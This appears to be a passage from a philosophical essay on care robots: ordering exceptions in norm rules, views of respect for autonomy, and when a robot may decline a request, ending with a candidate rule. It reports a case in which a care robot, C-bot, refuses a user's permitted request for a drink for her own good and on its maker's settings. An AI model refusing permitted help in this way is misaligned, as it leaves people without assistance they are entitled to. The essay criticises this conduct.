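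If a programmer entered these as three separate rules, the robot would have to both open the curtains and leave them closed for a resident who is undressed and distressed. Troquard and colleagues avoid this conflict by nesting the exceptions, so that the robot considers distress only after establishing that she is undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gets the same result by rewriting the rule as an ordered list of "if" and "else if". If the programmer put the distress exception first, the robot would open the curtains on a calm, undressed resident and keep them closed for a distressed one.

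Exceptions can also collide with rules that somebody wrote for a different danger. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use a prototype care robot as their example. It helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for emergency support after a fall or a fire. The first version of its rules included these two:

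- After a fall, call within four minutes, unless the person doesn't assent. In that case, don't call within four minutes.
- After a smoke alarm, call within two minutes.

Suppose a woman falls and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute after her fall, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth, so the robot will break one of them whatever it does. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which one rule requires a system to notify a caregiver and another blocks the notification.

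Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which always leaves at least a minute for the call about the fire. But the woman's refusal would then also last only one minute, after which the rule would let the robot call about her hip. It would be better to rank the rules, so that the alarm lifts the ban for a call about the fire and her refusal still covers the fall. Calinescu and colleagues do give the alarm priority in describing how the robot would apply the rules in operation, but they use a single "call" action for both emergencies.

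A different check revealed a worse fault in the first version of the rule. That version also forbade the robot to call for help when a person was unconscious, because she couldn't assent. The corrected rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent, so the robot needs a way to check whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" The rule still doesn't distinguish a lucid refusal from a delirious one.

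A duty to help is consistent with a refusal rule if the exceptions are ordered, but a very bad rule can also be consistent. For example, "Help, unless the manufacturer prefers not to" contains no contradiction. The third claim, about respect, therefore has to limit which exceptions a designer may write.

### Two views of respect

On one view, respecting a person means recognising her authority over her own life. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, gives the example that parents may put a small child's welfare ahead of her protests against eating broccoli, but fail to respect their middle-aged daughter if they urge it on her against her wishes. In Darwall's view, this is wrong even if eating it would make her better off, after counting her annoyance and the value to her of deciding for herself. She has the authority to demand, "within certain limits", that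 others let her make her own choices.

Darwall distinguishes this demand from the view that autonomy is a good to be increased. Suppose that if you interfere with one person's choice, the shock will stop somebody else from interfering with a third person's choice in the same way. The amount of interference is the same whether or not you act, so wanting less interference gives you no reason to hold back. But the first person can still demand that you leave her alone. If this also holds within a single life, the decisions Marie will be able to make in three years cannot justify overruling her today.

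Doing what a person wants may not be enough either. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that someone can act as a person wills, because she wills it, and still fail to respect her will. A robot that weighed Marie's wish to walk against her risk of falling, and let her walk because the wish outweighed the risk, seems to be an example, because it would treat her decision as one more fact about her welfare.

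Another view starts with what people need in order to choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes respecting people's autonomy from cultivating it. Relational accounts of autonomy, which feminist philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar have developed, hold that people gain and keep the ability to choose through their relationships with others. Choosing requires some confidence in one's own judgement, more than one acceptable option, and somebody who listens. A woman whose family has treated her as a burden for years may say "don't trouble yourself" without having chosen very freely. On this view, respecting her means supporting her continuing ability to choose.

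The ability to choose isn't the same as independence, so someone who defends a robot's refusal to help as support for the user's autonomy has to show that the refusal helps the user to choose, and not just to walk without help.

The two views usually agree on when a robot may decline, though for different reasons.

| Ground for declining | Respect as recognising authority | Respect as supporting the ability to choose |
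|---|---|---|
| The robot can't do it | Declining wrongs nobody, but the robot should say so in time for her to decide what to do instead | It should also help her find another way |
| Danger to others | Her authority doesn't cover other people's bodies | Their ability to choose needs protection too |
| Something more urgent | The other person also has a claim to help | She should hear when her turn will come, so that she can plan |
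| Damage to the robot | The owner decides, which may be her | The same, but she should know what she would lose if it broke |
| Unlawful or wrong | It depends on whose rights the act would violate | The same, and she should get reasons that she can dispute |
| Risk to the asker | Warn her, then help | Help her understand the risk and try; decline only if an injury could take away her ability to decide |
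| Her own good, with no danger in the help itself | No ground for declining | Perhaps a ground, if the help is wearing away her ability to choose |

Darwall's demand to be left to choose does not by itself include a claim to be helped. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, argues that forcibly suppressing competent people's irrational and self-harming acts offends their dignity. But a stranger who refuses to fetch whisky for Emma, the frail alcoholic, does not suppress any act of hers. Emma's claim to help comes from the assistance duty. People have put a robot in her home to carry out her decisions, and she relies on it. If they have it refuse because they think she has decided badly, they replace her decision with theirs, which is what Darwall objects to.

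### Whether a robot has standing to refuse

It might seem that a robot shouldn't refuse anything, because it lacks what entitles a human helper to refuse:

1. A human helper may decline a request that goes against her conscience.
2. Nothing else entitles a helper to decline a request that she is able to carry out.
3. A robot has no conscience.
4. So when a robot declines, its refusal is only the will of the people who designed it.
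5. Designers have no right to impose their will on the user.
6. Therefore a robot should never decline a request that it is able to carry out.

*An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (Millar, 2016) describes a case that fits this argument well. Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic, has broken her pelvis and an arm, and rents a care robot, C-bot, so she can leave hospital early. Within a week, C-bot calculates that she has drunk more than its safety profile allows and refuses to bring her another drink, which she would have poured herself if she hadn't been injured. Millar attributes the paternalism to C-bot's code and settings, and thinks the manufacturer might well have chosen them to limit its own liability.

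Millar also cites a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative about a driverless car that must either hit a child in the road or swerve and kill its passenger. In the poll, 77% of respondents said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide what the car should do, but they were almost evenly split on whether the decision belonged to the user or to lawmakers. So people who reject the engineers' authority don't necessarily want to give all of it to the user, at least when a child's life is at stake.

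Designers decide what a machine should aim for, even if they don't decide everything it does. Misselhorn points out in *Machine Ethics in Care* that programmers don't prescribe each move of a chess program, and couldn't, because it plays far better than they do. This is a good reason to doubt that designers foresee everything, but it doesn't answer the argument about standing, because the programmers still decided that the program should try to win. Similarly, if C-bot learned for itself how many drinks Mia could take, its makers would still have decided that it should limit them. Misselhorn also holds that such a machine can't bear responsibility for what it does, so the responsibility has to lie with people.

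It is better to accept that the refusal expresses the designers' will and ask whether they have a duty to build the robot that way. If a care company sent a human carer who took away other residents' walking frames whenever someone asked her to, the company would be at fault. It would be equally at fault if it sent a robot that did the same, because companies still have duties to other people when they act through machines. The fifth premise is therefore false for these requests, since a designer who protects other residents isn't just imposing a preference.

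The second premise is false for a related reason. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot that won't send phishing emails and call its refusal "conscientious objection." But the recipients are third parties with a right not to be defrauded, and that right justifies the refusal whether or not the person or robot given the order has a conscience. An employee without scruples would also have to refuse, and so would the manufacturer of an assistant that could send the emails.

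Neither reply helps C-bot's maker much. No third party has a claim that Mia stay sober in her own home, and a company's wish to avoid lawsuits isn't a duty to her. The company could have asked her in advance to agree to a limit. As Millar notes, a hospital patient who consents to a course of treatment allows the nurse to make many smaller decisions without asking again. But Mia was surprised to be cut off, so apparently nobody had asked her. The argument about standing therefore succeeds against refusals that serve only the user's own good, though it doesn't justify a ban on all refusals.

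Misselhorn proposes that a robot's refusals express the user's will instead of the designer's. Her "moral avatar" would present the user with situations in which values conflict, such as health and privacy, and infer from the answers how the user ranks them. It would keep adjusting that ranking as the user lived with it, and the user could override it at any time. She intends it for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. Such a robot might remind Emma that she wanted to drink less, but it would bring the whisky if she overrode it. The user's values couldn't be the only basis for a refusal rule, because a robot that followed an inconsiderate user's values would also be inconsiderate, and somebody would still have to protect the neighbours.

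### Conscientious objection in health care

Doctors and nurses can sometimes refuse to provide treatment that a patient has a right to receive. In Great Britain, the Abortion Act 1967 lets people with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in an abortion unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, requires objectors to tell patients that they can see another doctor. If a patient can't readily arrange this herself, the objecting doctor must make sure that someone does. Ontario's medical regulator goes further by requiring an "effective referral" to a willing and available provider. The province's Court of Appeal upheld that rule in 2019 against a challenge by doctors who said that referring a patient made them complicit in something they believed to be wrong.

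Millar describes the case of Jane, who is dying of cancer and has an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks her heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. She wants it switched off so that it won't shock her painfully at the end of her life. Her doctor refuses because he thinks this would amount to assisted suicide. Under American guidance from 2010, he need not switch off the device himself, but he should involve a colleague who will. His objection then delays Jane, but she still gets what she is entitled to.

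A robot that declines a request should have a stricter duty than a doctor to refer the person to someone else, because it has no integrity to protect and can't feel complicit in what somebody else does later. If it won't bring a user something she is entitled to, it should tell her who can, and contact that person for her if she can't do so herself. The comparison also suggests that a robot should have fewer grounds for refusing, since a patient can often see another doctor but a bedridden man may have only one robot.

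One of the robot's makers might object on grounds of conscience to helping people drink. But British law doesn't give everyone distantly involved in an act the right to refuse. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court decided that two senior midwives could refuse to take part directly in abortions, but not to supervise the staff who did. An engineer in California is less directly involved in Emma's drinking than those midwives were in the abortions. If the company won't make a robot that carries alcohol, it should say so before she relies on the robot.

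Some requests shouldn't be referred to anyone else. When a man tells the robot to take away his neighbour Anna's walking frame, the robot shouldn't look for someone else to do it. It also shouldn't find someone to drop the bedridden man from his balcony, but it should find someone for him to talk to.

### A candidate rule

The rule below was assembled for this discussion from the arguments about helping, waiving and declining. No company or standards body has proposed or tested it. For each possible action, considered one at a time, the robot checks the clauses in order and follows the first that applies.

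1. If the action would almost certainly kill or badly injure somebody, the robot doesn't do it, whoever asks. If a person asked for it, the robot fetches someone to talk to them.
2. If doing as the user says would endanger or wrong somebody who hasn't agreed, or neglect somebody whose need is more urgent, the robot protects that person first.
3. If the user faces grave harm and either doesn't answer or shows a specific sign of not understanding, the robot calls someone and tells the user so. It doesn't use force.
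4. If the user refuses help, the robot doesn't give it. It may offer again later.
5. If the user asks for something that puts only him or her at risk, the robot names the risk and checks that the user understands it. It then does what the user decides.
6. If the user asks for anything else, the robot does it. It may mention a worry once, but it may not withhold or delay help for the user's own good, apart from a delay that the user chose.
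7. If the user hasn't asked, the robot gives only the kinds of help, and sends only the reports, that the user has agreed to.

Whenever the robot declines or fails to help, it says why. If the user is entitled to the help, the robot also finds another way for them to get it. A separate control lets anyone stop the robot, unless stopping would drop or trap someone.

In the notation used above, let *c*₁ be the condition in the first clause and *a*₁ the response it requires, and so on. The first three clauses are then

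O(*a*₁ | *c*₁),
O(*a*₂ | ¬*c*₁ ∧ *c*₂),
O(*a*₃ | ¬*c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂ ∧ *c*₃).

Each clause applies only if the earlier ones don't, so the robot can never have opposite instructions about the same action. Suppose the woman falls and refuses a call, and then the smoke alarm sounds. The second clause requires the robot to call the fire brigade to protect the people upstairs. Under the fourth clause, she can still refuse a call about her hip, because that is a separate action. If the fourth clause came before the second, she could forbid both calls.

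The seventh clause is there because consistent rules can still leave something out. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for checking such rules, calls a set "insufficient" if a system can follow every rule in it and still do something undesirable. Without the seventh clause, the robot could text María's son every time she slept badly. No other clause would apply, because she has neither asked for the messages nor refused them.

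Here is the rule applied to six earlier cases.

| Case | Clause | What the robot does | Do the two views of respect agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bedridden man orders the robot to drop him from the balcony | 1 | Declines, asks about pain, fetches someone | Yes. His authority doesn't oblige others to kill him, and death would end his ability to choose |
| A resident wants the robot to take away Anna's walking frame | 2 | Declines, says that she needs it, tells the staff | Yes |
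| A man with dementia sets off for work at three in the morning, in freezing weather | 3 | Tells him the time, wakes his wife or calls the carer, and says so | Yes, if he doesn't understand the danger |
| A lucid woman with a sore hip refuses a call because she fears a care home | 4 | Leaves a telephone and water within reach, asks if it may check on her | Only partly |
| The bedridden man wants to stand, although his legs may give way | 5 | Names the risk and helps him if he still wants to | Mostly |
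| Marie asks for water that her nurse would like her to fetch | 6 | Brings it, and may suggest a walk | Not always |

The rule requires somebody to judge what counts as a bad injury or a specific sign, and a robot may get either wrong. If two residents fall at once, the second clause ranks them only if one need is more urgent. The designer should therefore require the robot to go to one resident and call a human for the other, and should specify how it chooses when the needs are equally urgent.

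### Where the two views part

The woman who fears a care home understands her injury and has decided. If respect means recognising her authority, the robot should accept her refusal. Someone who thinks respect means support would first want to improve her options, because she is choosing between an untreated hip and the loss of her home. The robot could offer to call a friend, and somebody could promise her that one fall won't decide where she lives. If the promise was credible enough to remove her fear, she might well accept help. But no robot can make that promise on the family's behalf, and if nobody makes it, the two views may recommend different things. Under the candidate rule, the robot would accept her refusal.

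The two views also differ about people who agree to too much. María may accept her son's alerts because she wants the arguments to end. A designer who looks only at her authority would count this as consent if she understood what she was agreeing to. A designer who wants to support her choice would also ask whether she could have said no without losing Matthew's help or goodwill, and would have someone else talk to her alone. The second view protects her better here, without overruling her.

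Marie's request for water is a weaker test than it seems, because refusing it would mainly protect her ability to walk. The conflict is clearer in the hypothetical case of a widow who asks her robot to decide everything, including her clothes, her meals and which friends to ring. After a year, she no longer trusts herself to choose a soup. She understands the arrangement and wants it to continue, so on Darwall's view she is entitled to keep it. On a relational view, the robot may be damaging her ability to decide for herself, which it ought to support, and it would show her more respect by offering her two soups and waiting for her to choose.

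Under the sixth clause, the robot may mention its makers' worry once, but must then choose Marie's soup. A designer who favours support could change the clause so that the robot first asks her to choose, and chooses for her only if she asks again. This would be a small imposition and might do her good. But the same reasoning has no obvious limit. A carer can describe almost any refusal as support, even refusing to bring Marie's water, and may tell a person who objects that her objection shows how much support she needs. If the robot defers to Marie too readily, she can still change her mind tomorrow, and her friends can encourage her to choose her own soup.
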